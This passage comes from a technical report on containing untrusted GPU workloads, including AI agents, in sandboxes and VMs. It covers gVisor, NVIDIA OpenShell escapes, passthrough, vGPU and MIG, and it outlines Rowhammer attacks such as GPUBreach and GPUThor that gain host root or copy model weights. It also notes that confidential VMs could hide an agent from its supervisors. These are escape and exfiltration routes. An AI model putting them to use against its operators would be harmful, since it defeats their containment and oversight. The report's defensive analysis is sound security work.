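A filter that misses some flaws can still be useful against others, such as CVE-2025-23300, an error in the handling of an unusual kind of memory that few programs need. Mistakes in rarely used commands may go unnoticed for longer because ordinary use tests them less often.

The same reasoning supports blocking undocumented commands, as ibondarenko1 proposed. A maintainer replied that the project tries to expose "as little as possible" while keeping most CUDA programs working. luiscape applied this principle to the profiling change, dropping an extra device file, `/dev/nvidia-uvm-tools`, after a review because profiling didn't strictly require it.

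How much a shorter allowlist helps depends on the attacker. Suppose a driver has 40 exploitable flaws and nvproxy blocks the commands that lead to 30 of them. Someone who copies a published attack will probably fail. An attacker who can spend months looking for a new flaw has less code to search, but needs to find only one of the remaining ten. Model weights can be valuable enough to attract attackers willing to do that search, so blocking most of the flaws may not be enough to protect them.

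gVisor's nvproxy keeps a record of driver objects that could also support stricter checks on handles. NVIDIA's driver already checks which program owns an object, so a second check would help only where the driver's check was wrong, which is a real benefit given how many flaws the driver has. But nvproxy's record would have to match the driver's exactly, even when freeing one object frees dozens below it, or working programs would fail.

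Another approach is to accept that attackers will find flaws and limit what they gain. Metzger, Markettos and colleagues (2025), in *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments*, describe a "seemingly endless tide" of GPU driver flaws. They propose taking kernel privileges away from the low-level driver, either by running it as an ordinary process or by using CHERI, a processor design that limits the memory each pointer can reach. A flaw in a command that jobs need would then no longer automatically give an attacker control of the host's kernel. The driver would presumably still manage every job's GPU memory, so weights on the card could remain at risk.

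### gVisor's warning about TPUs

gVisor's developers are frank about what their proxy for TPUs, Google's AI chips, can't do. gVisor's TPU guide warns that sandboxed programs don't get the same isolation from the host's hardware as programs that use only the CPU. It repeats the warning about drivers: if a permitted ioctl leads to a flaw in the TPU driver, gVisor is vulnerable too.

Both the TPU and GPU guides also state that gVisor does not validate DMA buffers. DMA, or direct memory access, lets a device read and write memory without going through the CPU. If a program gives the device the wrong address, the device may read or overwrite memory at that address with no further system call for the sentry to intercept.

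Newer TPUs use Linux's VFIO interface, which could in theory restrict the memory the device can reach. gVisor doesn't set up this restriction, and the guide leaves it to the user's application. A restriction set up by the application may prevent accidents, but it offers little protection when the operator distrusts that application.

The two guides use the same words to describe their checks, mentioning only seccomp rules on ioctls. This understates the GPU checks, since nvproxy also has lists of commands and classes.

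### What OpenShell's promise covers

NVIDIA claims much more confidently that OpenShell, its open-source sandbox for AI agents, provides GPU computing "without relaxing any other access controls" (*What is the best way to give a sandboxed agent GPU access*, 2026). NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime enables GPU passthrough for an agent* (2026), updated on 11 June, lists the controls that stay active: file restrictions, a seccomp filter, a network proxy and an unprivileged user account.

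By default, OpenShell blocks every outgoing connection that the operator hasn't approved, even when the agent has a GPU. An agent that managed to read model weights would still have trouble sending them anywhere.

The promise doesn't cover the driver, however. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* shows that an OpenShell policy can cover files, the process's user account and network connections, but has no setting for driver commands. Programs send those commands through the ioctl system call, which is not among the calls that the seccomp filter blocks, as listed in NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*. In OpenShell's container modes, "GPU passthrough" means device sharing, so an agent can apparently send any command to the host's driver.

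OpenShell's device list was also broad by default. According to its mid-2026 roadmap, requesting a GPU under Docker or Podman gave the sandbox access to every GPU on the machine. The developers planned to change the default to one.

The security policy's protections depend on the GPU driver, although NVIDIA is right that the GPU option and the policy are separate settings. NVIDIA explains that the host's kernel enforces both the seccomp filter and Landlock, the Linux feature that OpenShell uses to restrict file access. The GPU driver runs in that kernel, so an attacker who gained control of the kernel through a driver flaw could switch off both.

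Requesting a GPU can also loosen the policy itself, contrary to NVIDIA's promise. CUDA writes thread names to files in `/proc`, the directory where Linux presents information about running processes, but NVIDIA's example policy makes that directory read-only. *fix(sandbox): restore GPU procfs baseline* (elezar, 2026) describes a change that resolves the conflict by making all of `/proc` writable whenever a user requests a GPU. The project accepted the change on 3 June, eight days before NVIDIA updated its page to say that a GPU does not "modify or relax" any part of the policy.

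elezar's May draft, *fix(sandbox): restore GPU filesystem baseline* (2026), had a narrower exception that allowed programs to write to files in `/proc` without giving them full access to the directory. The final version took the simpler route, and elezar left it to a later change to let users state the exception in their policy. The extra risk is probably small, because the agent's unprivileged account still can't write to most of `/proc`. An operator who relied on NVIDIA's page would nevertheless have been wrong about what the agent could write to.

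Adding GPUs may also mean doing without user namespaces, a safeguard that OpenShell leaves off by default. NVIDIA recommends turning it on for clusters without GPUs. For clusters with GPUs, NVIDIA describes compatibility as "unverified" and advises separate tests first.

### The OpenShell escape of August 2026

On 25 August 2026 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-65093, a flaw that could let an attacker escape from OpenShell's sandbox on Linux. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026), a record from Croatia's national computer-security team, lists a severity of 9.9 out of 10. An attacker needs only low privileges and can exploit the flaw over a network without any action by a user. The record also lists the flaw's scope as "changed", which means the damage extends beyond the faulty component.

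The record doesn't identify the faulty component or mention the GPU or its driver. The flaw is therefore not evidence that sharing a GPU let anyone out of OpenShell. It does show that an agent might have escaped without a flaw in the GPU driver.

Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's bulletin covered 18 flaws in OpenShell and a related product, NemoClaw. In a second OpenShell flaw that also scored 9.9, the interface that creates sandboxes failed to reject some forbidden input. A less severe flaw, CVE-2026-65092, made it possible to bypass OpenShell's rules for web requests on Linux by manipulating a request's path. NVIDIA had named network policy among the controls that stay fully active when an agent receives a GPU, and this flaw weakened it whether or not the agent had one.

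## Does giving a virtual machine its own GPU solve the problem?

Giving a virtual machine its own GPU solves most of the driver problem, provided the machine gets the whole card. The untrusted job then sends its commands to an NVIDIA driver in the guest's kernel, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in that driver gains control of the guest but not the host. The attacker could still escape through the hypervisor, the card itself or the links between cards. If the operator divides one card among several virtual machines, the host has to run NVIDIA's software again and is exposed to its flaws.

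### How PCI passthrough works

A GPU can use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write the computer's main memory, so a guest that controls the card could use it to copy the host's memory. PCI passthrough, which gives a guest direct control of a card, therefore relies on the IOMMU (input-output memory management unit), hardware that translates the memory addresses a device uses and blocks any that the host has not allowed.

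Suppose a server has 512 GB of memory, and the operator wants to give one GPU to a guest with 64 GB:

1. The host detaches the card from its current driver and attaches it to VFIO. Linux has to hand over a whole IOMMU group, which is the smallest set of devices that the hardware can keep apart from the rest.
2. The hypervisor sets aside the guest's 64 GB and keeps it in place, because the card may use any part of it at any time.
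3. VFIO fills in the IOMMU's table for the card. The guest's address 5 GB might lead to 205 GB in the host's memory. Address 70 GB has no entry, so the IOMMU blocks any attempt to use it.
4. The hypervisor makes the card's registers and memory appear among the guest's own addresses. It continues to handle some of the card's configuration and to deliver its interrupts, the signals that tell a processor a device needs attention.
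5. The guest's kernel starts, finds what looks like an ordinary PCI card and loads nvidia.ko.

Once a virtual machine has its own GPU, the guest's driver and programs exchange data and instructions with the card directly. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* explains that, to the host, this "simply turns the VM into a userspace driver", meaning that the guest controls the device without the host kernel's privileges.

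*NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines*, a guide from the open-source cloud platform Cozystack, uses only VFIO's open-source module on the host for passthrough. The guide warns that the setup will not complete on a host that already has NVIDIA's driver installed from Ubuntu's packages.

### What an attacker gains from a driver flaw

An untrusted job that exploits a use-after-free like the one Quarkslab found would take over the host's kernel if it ran in a container. In a virtual machine with its own GPU, the same attack would give it root access to the guest, including any model weights or storage keys the operator put there.

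The attacker would need another flaw to reach the host, whether in the hypervisor, the host code that serves the guest, or the barriers around the GPU. A stolen password or an open network route might also work, and no hypervisor protects against those.

A flaw in the guest's GPU driver can still help an attacker escape the virtual machine, because some attacks on hypervisors require root access in the guest. Unlike a cloud customer, who has root from the start, an AI agent running under an unprivileged account in its operator's virtual machine would have to gain it, and could do so through the driver flaw.

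### Three hypervisor flaws in three months

KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, confines each guest with a table that translates the guest's memory addresses into the host's. In November 2026, researchers at Terra Security disclosed a way for a guest to replace that table with its own. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) describes how the flaw worked on AMD-based hosts that allowed nested virtualisation, in which a guest runs its own virtual machine.

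When a particular reset signal stopped the inner machine, KVM failed to switch the pointer back to the outer machine's table, so it still led to a page of memory that the kernel had already released. Once the kernel reused that page, the guest could fill it with forged entries pointing to any part of the host's memory, and the processor used them.

The researchers used the flaw to read about 127 GB of a DigitalOcean server's memory from a virtual machine they had rented. They tested writing to memory only on their own server, where the guest changed 32 bytes of the host kernel's memory. Red Hat gave the flaw a preliminary rating of 5.6, counting only a risk to availability, which seems inconsistent with both results. The Linux kernel's security team scored it 8.8.

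A security fix introduced the flaw in 2022. The flaw did not affect Intel hosts, and many of the cloud companies the researchers surveyed were safe because they had not enabled nested virtualisation on AMD. Few GPU jobs need to run their own virtual machines, so turning the feature off is a precaution that would disrupt little. In September, The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) reported a similar route from guest to host on ARM processors, also with nested virtualisation enabled, so the same precaution would have helped there.

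The October flaw, nicknamed PwnEscape, did not depend on that feature. It was in the host kernel's code for handling network packets from guests. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai used it against the cloud company Vercel's live sandboxes. Each packet sent from the guest could carry about 32 bytes of the host's memory. An access key might fit in one or two packets, but 140 GB of model weights would take more than four billion, even if the attacker could choose which memory to leak.

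Yibelo also crashed a host and gained administrator control of one, but only on lab machines set up to match Vercel's. Vercel reported that nobody in its security challenge had read a customer's files or secrets.

None of the three attacks involved a GPU. They show that a virtual machine can fail as a boundary, though it is probably still a much better one than a shared driver. A guest's requests reach the host through a fairly small amount of code, which many companies examine because their whole business depends on it. By contrast, NVIDIA's September 2026 bulletin alone covered 98 driver flaws.

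That advantage may shrink as searching gets easier, because attackers can also use AI models. Yibelo's team used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, as the main reasoning engine in its research, while people directed the work and checked the results.

### Can the card get around the IOMMU?

The IOMMU protects the host only if the operating system configures it properly. Zhu (2017) replaced the code on one of the small processors inside an NVIDIA GPU, and the altered card could read and write any of the CPU's memory when nothing restricted its DMA. The paper also describes ways to subvert the IOMMU.

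The paper is almost ten years old, and its attack would be harder to repeat today because newer NVIDIA cards check for NVIDIA's signature before they run most of their firmware. The check stops an attacker from substituting other firmware, but it doesn't remove flaws in NVIDIA's own firmware.

A newer attack, GPUBreach, left the IOMMU switched on and did not need to break it. The Hacker News (2026) quotes one of its researchers, Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto, who explained that the attack corrupts the driver's data in buffers that the card is allowed to use. The driver trusts that data and then writes outside its proper bounds in the kernel. (GPUBreach relies on Rowhammer, a way of disturbing memory cells by accessing their neighbours repeatedly.)

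An IOMMU can control which memory a GPU reaches, but not what privileged software does with the data in that memory. The host's driver relies on this data when the GPU is shared, but with PCI passthrough the guest's driver does, so an attacker who corrupts the data should gain control of only the guest's kernel. VFIO manages access to the GPU without interpreting the GPU driver's data structures, so the host relies on much less data that an attacker could corrupt.

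### What the next tenant inherits

A cloud company can delete a virtual machine when a customer leaves, but the GPU goes to the next customer. VFIO normally resets a device between users if the device supports it. A reset stops running work and restarts the GPU's processors, but it doesn't rewrite firmware in the GPU's permanent storage, so an attacker who managed to alter that firmware could keep control of the GPU after the reset.

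A guest might use its GPU to attack the host. In *Protecting against Persistently Compromised PCI Devices*, Obenour describes an attack in which a guest compromises a device, waits for the host to restart and then exploits the host during boot. The host is vulnerable then because, for compatibility, the IOMMU is off when the boot firmware hands control to the operating system. GPUs may also need the host to run an option ROM, a small program stored on the card, before they can start.

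Obenour's conclusion that "GPU passthrough isn't secure" is too broad to apply to every data centre. The talk uses component names from Qubes OS, a desktop system that isolates devices in separate virtual machines, and the attack works only if the card stays compromised after a reset. If firmware signing works as intended, an attacker first has to find a flaw in it.

But the scenario is a good reason not to assume that a reset fully cleans the card. Obenour's defence is to block unauthorised DMA from the first instruction the host runs, which requires Intel's Boot Guard or AMD's Platform Secure Boot. Those features verify the earliest boot code, so an attacker can't replace the code that turns the protection on undetected. An operator who rents out cards should therefore check how the server boots as well as how the hypervisor runs.

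### Links between GPUs

Large models often need several GPUs that exchange data constantly. NVIDIA connects them through NVLink, a direct link between cards, and NVSwitch chips, which join many such links. This traffic doesn't use PCI, so the IOMMU that limits a card's access to main memory doesn't restrict it.

If a server gives four of its eight GPUs to one virtual machine and four to another, the switches have to keep the two groups apart. NVIDIA's Fabric Manager, the program that configures the switches, can divide them into partitions to do this. According to NVIDIA's release notes, version 26.7.0 of the GPU Operator can restrict a virtual machine's request for several GPUs to a valid partition. This optional feature works on supported HGX servers (NVIDIA's multi-GPU systems) and on single-node NVL machines.

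The partition has to match the GPUs assigned to each guest. Otherwise, a guest with four correctly assigned GPUs could have links to a fifth, or lack links between its own. The Fabric Manager also has to run outside the guests, so multi-GPU passthrough may add NVIDIA management software to the trusted part of the system even though the host needs no ordinary GPU driver.

### vGPU brings the host driver back

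A job often needs less than a whole data-centre GPU, and NVIDIA's vGPU software lets several virtual machines share one. Each virtual machine runs an NVIDIA driver and has what appears to be its own GPU. A program on the host, the vGPU manager, creates these virtual GPUs and handles some of the virtual machines' requests.

Recent cards use SR-IOV, a PCI feature that makes one card appear as several devices, which the host can assign to different guests. Older generations, up to the A100, use a Linux mechanism called mediated devices and rely more on software to divide the card. Cozystack's guide covers both. An operator can split an L40S with 48 GB of memory into two virtual GPUs with 24 GB each, four with 12 GB or six with 8 GB.

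vGPU differs from passthrough even when SR-IOV gives each guest something that looks like a PCI device. Cozystack's instructions load nvidia.ko on the host and run the vGPU manager in a privileged container that can see all the host's processes. Unlike a container, a guest doesn't get the host's device files, but its requests can still reach NVIDIA code on the host.

Through CVE-2025-23284, a malicious guest could cause a stack buffer overflow in the vGPU manager, in which the manager wrote past the end of a temporary storage area. GCVE (2025) reproduces NVIDIA's warning that this might let an attacker run code, read information or alter data. An attacker who did so would have escaped the virtual machine without finding a flaw in KVM.

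NVIDIA scored this flaw at 7.8 and listed its scope as "unchanged", as it did for the use-after-free that Quarkslab found. For an operator who relies on virtual machines to separate customers, the score is again too low. Changing only the scope would raise it to 8.8.

Other flaws affected the isolation between guests. CVE-2025-23285 let a guest reach resources that belonged to the whole card, which might cause a denial of service, according to GCVE. CVE-2025-23290 let a guest obtain measurements of the whole GPU's activity, though GCVE rates that attack as difficult. Work in other virtual machines might influence these measurements, so they might reveal when another guest was busy or something about the kind of work it was doing, but they would not contain its model's weights.

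Errors in the manager continued into 2026. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24200 (GCVE-0-2026-24200)* (2026), published on 26 May, describes another use-after-free involving stack memory, which could allow code execution, among other effects. The affected versions include 595.58.02, the host driver Cozystack had used to verify its guide four weeks earlier, so an operator who followed the guide exactly would soon have needed an update.

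### The critical flaw of September 2026

The most severe entry in NVIDIA's bulletin of 30 September 2026 was CVE-2026-47574, a flaw in the Linux vGPU manager with a score of 9.9. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports 16 vGPU flaws in the bulletin. Subtracting Security NEXT's display-driver figures from that report's totals leaves one critical, 13 high-severity and two medium-severity vGPU flaws.

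Neither news report explains how an attacker would trigger CVE-2026-47574, so it is too early to call it a proven escape from a guest. If NVIDIA used version 3.1 of the CVSS standard, as it did for CVE-2025-23284, its score of 9.9 is possible only for a flaw that an attacker can exploit over a network and whose damage extends beyond the faulty component. A flaw that breaks the boundary around a guest would fit that description, but so would one that exposes a management interface to attack.

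HardverFokusz.hu presents the bulletin as an update for older cards from the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations. Security NEXT mentions no such limit, so operators of newer GPUs should check NVIDIA's version list before assuming they are safe.

These flaws in the vGPU manager would not matter with PCI passthrough, because the host would not be running the manager. An operator who moves from whole cards to vGPU to save money therefore loses much of passthrough's protection, even though every job still has its own virtual machine.

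### MIG and MPS

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides supported cards in hardware. Each instance gets its own share of the computing units, cache and memory, so a busy job in one instance has less effect on the speed of jobs in the others and can't normally use their memory. Older ways of sharing a card may just let jobs take turns.

MIG separates jobs and their memory on the card, but not in the host's kernel. Two containers with separate MIG instances still send their commands to the same kernel driver, nvidia.ko. A driver flaw that gives one container control of the kernel also gives it control over the other.

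The driver also has to set up the partitions correctly. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24197* covers an error in the Linux driver's MIG management, where the settings that route memory traffic had an insecure default. Changing the partitions could corrupt data or cause a hang. NVIDIA lists denial of service as the consequence, and the score of 6.5 includes no loss of integrity, which is a little surprising for a flaw that can corrupt data. The safest time to change partitions is probably when no job is using the card.

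The Multi-Process Service (MPS), which gVisor's engineers considered blocking, offers much less isolation. It combines work from several programs, which helps when each is too small to keep the GPU busy, but a fault in one program could crash the others. MPS makes sense for one user's cooperating programs but is a poor way to share a GPU between unrelated users.

| Arrangement | What a job receives | NVIDIA code on the host that it can reach |
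|---|---|---|
| PCI passthrough | A whole card in a virtual machine | Normally none |
| vGPU | A share of a card in a virtual machine | vGPU manager, which relies on the host's driver |
| Container with MIG | A fixed hardware partition | Kernel driver |
| Container with MPS | Part of the card's computing capacity | Kernel driver and MPS |

A guest that owns a whole card can also divide it with MIG among its own containers. An attacker who exploits a driver flaw could then reach those containers, but would still have to get past the hypervisor to reach anyone else. This suits a customer who trusts all of their own jobs and wants to use the card fully.

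### GPU containers inside virtual machines

Many organisations run their jobs as containers on Kubernetes and don't want to manage virtual machines by hand. Kata Containers, an open-source project, starts a small virtual machine for each pod, which is a group of one or more containers that run together. The user still supplies an ordinary container image.

When a pod requests a GPU, Kata's runtime has a hypervisor start a virtual machine and attaches the card through VFIO. The guest's kernel loads the NVIDIA driver, and an agent in the guest creates the container. Because the container's GPU files are also prepared inside the guest, a malicious image that exploited one of the toolkit flaws would ordinarily reach the guest's files, not the physical host's.

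NVIDIA's GPU Operator supports this arrangement. Version 26.3.0 deprecates an earlier installation tool in favour of the Kata project's own and adds support for a component that offers GPUs to Kata's virtual machines. The operator also supports KubeVirt, which runs full virtual machines on Kubernetes. Version 26.7.0 can assign whole GPUs to these machines through Kubernetes' newer system for requesting devices. This requires Kubernetes 1.34.2 or later and driver version 580 or later, and some optional parts of the system are still in alpha.

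The same release lets containers and virtual machines use different GPUs on one server. This loses part of passthrough's security benefit, because the host has to run NVIDIA's driver for the containers, and a flaw in that driver then endangers the virtual machines too. KBY Technologies suggested a similar route for the break-in at NHN Cloud. An operator who chooses passthrough for its security should keep ordinary GPU containers off those servers.

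Amazon designed Firecracker, the small hypervisor that Vercel uses for its sandboxes, with very few virtual devices so that it would start quickly and leave little code for a guest to attack. For years it had no PCI bus, so it couldn't give a guest access to a PCI card.

Firecracker gained optional PCI support in 2025, which removed that obstacle, but supporting virtual PCI devices is not the same as passing through a physical GPU. Memory is a harder problem. Firecracker's users often run many small guests on one server and promise them more memory in total than the server has. But a guest with a passed-through GPU needs its memory to stay in place, since the card may write to it without warning. Firecracker is also commonly used to save a running guest and restore it later, which becomes difficult when part of the guest's state is on the card.

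It is unclear whether general GPU support has followed. NVIDIA's 2026 release notes mention Kata and KubeVirt but not Firecracker, so a company building a GPU sandbox now would find either of those easier to use.

### Confidential computing protects the guest

GPU confidential computing is designed to protect a guest from its host, not to contain an untrusted job. A hospital might use it to process patient records on a cloud company's GPUs without having to trust the company's administrators.

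The processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the hypervisor can't obtain. In a special mode, the GPU blocks the host from its protected memory and encrypts its connection with the guest's driver. Before sending any data, the guest can request attestation, a signed report that shows which firmware the card is running and how it is configured. The hospital can refuse to continue if the report is wrong.

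A confidential virtual machine does not prevent a malicious guest from attacking the hypervisor. It can also make the operator's work harder, because the operator can no longer inspect the guest's memory to see what the job is doing. If the job is an untrusted AI agent, the virtual machine would protect the agent's secrets from the people trying to supervise it.

Confidential computing is more useful for protecting the model weights. Suppose an inference server runs in a confidential guest, and a neighbour exploits something like the November KVM flaw. The neighbour might still read the host's physical memory, but the inference server's memory should be encrypted. Confidential computing would not prevent the escape, but it would limit the damage. It would not help if the untrusted job ran in the same guest as the weights.

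NVIDIA has supported this combination on Kubernetes since GPU Operator 26.3.0. It does so through Confidential Containers, a project that uses Kata to run containers in encrypted guests.

### Speed, start-up and unused capacity

PCI passthrough should barely slow long calculations, because the hypervisor is not involved in the individual multiplications. Confidential computing adds encryption whenever data moves between the CPU and the GPU, so it slows a job that transfers data constantly more than one that loads a model and keeps it on the card.

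Operators have more reason to avoid virtual machines for short jobs, because each new guest has to start a kernel, set aside its memory and load the driver before any GPU work can begin. How the operator prepares the driver can affect this delay more than the boot itself. NVIDIA reports that when its driver container restarted on a Kubernetes server, recompiling the kernel modules could take several minutes, while reusing existing ones took seconds. These times are from hosts, but a guest image should likewise contain a driver that is ready to load.

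Unused capacity is the larger expense. Under passthrough, a job that needs 10 GB of GPU memory leaves 38 GB of a 48 GB L40S (79%) idle. With vGPU, the operator could fit four such jobs on the card, each with a 12 GB share.

Sharing a card through vGPU saves money, but it requires an NVIDIA subscription and more upkeep. On newer cards, each virtual GPU's settings disappear when the server restarts. In April 2026, Cozystack considered its own vGPU setup experimental and advised against using it in production until operators had automated restoring those settings. Passthrough is simpler to secure and run, but it means paying for the whole card even when a job uses only a quarter of it.

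## Can a GPU program attack through the hardware itself?

It can on some cards. Researchers at the University of Toronto used an ordinary CUDA program to flip bits in the GPU's memory and thereby gain root access to the host. They found no flips on the data-centre cards they tested.

Even a perfect filter on driver commands would not have prevented the flips, because the instructions that a program sends to the GPU don't pass through such a filter. The instructions in this attack also accessed only the program's own memory, which is allowed. They were harmful because of where that memory was on the chip.

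### How reading memory can change it

GPU memory is a form of DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh every cell regularly. In GDDR6, the memory on many workstation cards, this happens every 32 milliseconds.

A GPU's memory cells are arranged in rows, and the chip has to activate a whole row to read any part of it. Each activation slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program activates one row many thousands of times between refreshes, which may flip a bit in a nearby row. That row may belong to another program or to the driver, and the attacker doesn't need permission to use it.

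Researchers found Rowhammer in CPU memory more than ten years ago. Manufacturers responded with Target Row Refresh, a defence built into the memory chip that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers overload it with accesses to decoy rows.

### One, two and three flipped bits

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair errors. A very simple code would store each bit four times, so that 0000 and 1111 were the only valid patterns. Suppose the memory holds 0000:

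| Bits flipped | Pattern read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | The hardware restores 0000, the nearest valid pattern |
| Two | 0011 | Both valid patterns are equally near, so the hardware reports an error it can't correct |
| Three | 0111 | The nearest valid pattern is 1111, so the hardware "repairs" the data to the wrong value |

NVIDIA's error-correcting code uses much less check data, one byte for every 16 bytes of data, but it has the same weakness. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which three bits flipped and the GPU flipped a fourth while trying to correct them. The GPU recorded this as a successful repair, and the program continued with the wrong data.

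### GPUHammer and NVIDIA's first advice

In July 2025, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) presented GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA GPU's own memory. They used an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6, and found about 16 bit flips per gigabyte. The attack could not copy a model, but a single bit flip in another user's neural network cut its accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that NVIDIA urged customers to turn on system-level ECC. The advice was sound at the time, because GPUHammer's flips were too far apart for two to land in the same protected block. But ECC uses about 6% of the A6000's memory and can slow machine-learning jobs by up to 10%, so some operators leave it off. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found two cloud companies renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC disabled by default.

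### From a flipped bit to the whole card

Three attacks published in spring 2026, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, did much more with a few bit flips. They targeted the GPU's page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. NVIDIA's cards keep these tables in GPU memory, where Rowhammer can reach them.

In outline, GPUBreach works as follows:

1. The attacker finds a place in GPU memory where a bit will flip, and gets the driver to put part of the attacker's own page table there.
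2. The flip changes the physical location in one of the table's entries.
3. The attacker arranges for the new location to hold another part of the same page table. The program can then edit its own page table and give itself access to all of the GPU's memory.

The researchers used this access to copy the weights of seven-billion-parameter language models from another process. Each copy was about 16 GB and took about a minute and a half. They used the copies to identify each model's family and did not rebuild a working model, but an attacker with all the weights would have done the hardest part of rebuilding one.

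They also changed a single instruction in the GPU's loaded copy of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's linear-algebra library. This cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, with little change in speed. Checking the models' weights for tampering would not have detected the altered instruction.

### From the card to the host

A GPU page table can also point to CPU memory. The IOMMU limits which memory a device can reach. If it is off, an attacker who controls the page table can use the GPU to change the host kernel's data. GDDRHammer and GeForge gained control of the host this way. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings, so an operator can't assume it is protecting a machine.

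GPUBreach got past the IOMMU by placing forged data in buffers that the card is allowed to write to, because NVIDIA's driver trusted the data there. In one case, the driver copied pieces of a message from the card's firmware into a space with room for 16. It used the number given in the message to decide how many to copy, without checking that they would fit. A forged message could overwrite nearby data in the kernel, which gave the attacker root access.

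Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used data from the card without proper checks. Their attack on the host worked with driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. They also tested it on a laptop GPU and an L4, a data-centre card. Neither produced real bit flips, so they simulated them.

Rowhammer gave the attacker control of the card, and the driver flaws extended that control to the host. NVIDIA could fix the driver by adding ordinary checks on the card's messages. That would protect the host's kernel from this attack when the IOMMU is on, but other jobs' data on the card would remain exposed.

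The researchers reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. The GPUThor team later used the same route to the host, so at least one driver they tested in 2026 still had the flaws.

### GPUThor produces far more flips

Earlier GPU attacks directed many of their memory accesses at decoy rows. The Toronto researchers disclosed GPUThor in August 2026. It concentrates more of its accesses on the rows that cause bit flips, activating them up to 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. Lin and colleagues tested it on four workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. On each card, they hammered four memory banks (separate sections of a memory chip) for 24 hours each.

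All five attacks have results for the A6000:

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Host root with IOMMU on? | Shown with ECC on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | No | No |
| GeForge | 18 | No | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Yes | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | No | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Yes | Yes |

The A5000 was the most vulnerable card, with 377,552 bit flips per gigabyte. The researchers' claim of up to 23,500 times more flips than earlier attacks compares this result with GPUHammer's on an A6000, so part of the difference comes from the card. When they ran both methods on the same A5000, GPUThor produced 143 times as many flips as GPUHammer. On the A6000, it produced about 2,600 times as many.

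With ECC off, the extra flips cut the time an unprivileged program needed to gain root on an A6000 from almost 22 hours with GPUHammer's method to about one minute with GPUThor.

### How GPUThor gets past ECC

More flips also make it more likely that two or three will land in the same protected block. With ECC off, the four cards produced 387 double flips and two triple flips within 16-byte blocks. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

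The researchers could enable ECC only on their own A6000, because the cloud company that provided the other three cards didn't allow it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* therefore wrongly reports that GPUThor gained root on all four cards with ECC enabled.

On the A6000, the researchers recorded 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption across four banks. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reported 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption from a day of testing on one bank. Those figures probably come from an earlier version of the paper.

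Both kinds of error can lead to root access:

- After an uncorrectable error, the GPU stops every program running on it, but only after about ten milliseconds. During that time, the attacker's program can use the corrupted page table. This was long enough to take over a host with its IOMMU off, but too short for the more complicated GPUBreach route. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in suitable places.
- After a silent corruption, nothing stops. The researchers could therefore use the GPUBreach route and gain root with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

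The single silent corruption is weak evidence of how often such errors occur. But the paper's figures imply that an A6000 has 384 banks, so the search covered only about 1% of the card. An attacker who searched more of it would probably find more such errors.

ECC still makes the attack much slower. The researchers needed about four days to find usable errors on the card, and the attack itself then took less than two minutes. Error locations vary from card to card, so an attacker who gets a different GPU for each short job would have to restart the search each time. An attacker with a long-running job would have enough time to finish it.

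### Crashing the card

An attacker who only wants to disrupt other people's work doesn't need root. Each uncorrectable error on the A6000 kills every job on the card and makes the card unusable until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues caused about one such error per hour, and they estimate that this rate would take a cloud server down for 5.5 hours per day.

After each uncorrectable error, the GPU replaces the affected row with a spare at the next reset. Each bank has eight spares, and the A6000 used up one bank's spares within 18 hours. NVIDIA then considers the card defective and eligible for replacement, so a dishonest owner could wear out a working card to get a new one. Running out of spares also helps an attacker, because any further errors in that bank stay in the same place even after a restart.

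### NVIDIA's advice after GPUThor

NVIDIA published a new security notice on 21 August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing capacity for researchers, the notice recommends several measures together:

- turning on ECC and the IOMMU, and checking that the IOMMU is working
- using data-centre cards where security matters most
- watching for memory errors, row replacements and unexpected resets
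- reviewing how users share GPUs

OSG adds that a driver update alone can't fully fix a hardware problem.

NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route to the host. "Limit" is more accurate, because the IOMMU would have blocked the attack based on the 26 usable uncorrectable errors but did not stop the one based on silent corruption.

A sudden rise in corrected memory errors is a useful warning of an attack, since an attacker will usually cause many single-bit flips while looking for a double or triple one. But the GPU's count of these errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and silent corruption doesn't cause the GPU to replace the affected memory row.

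Lin and colleagues suggest stronger error correction, or memory that counts how often a program activates each row and refreshes neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Both would require new hardware.

### Data-centre cards and machines with one tenant

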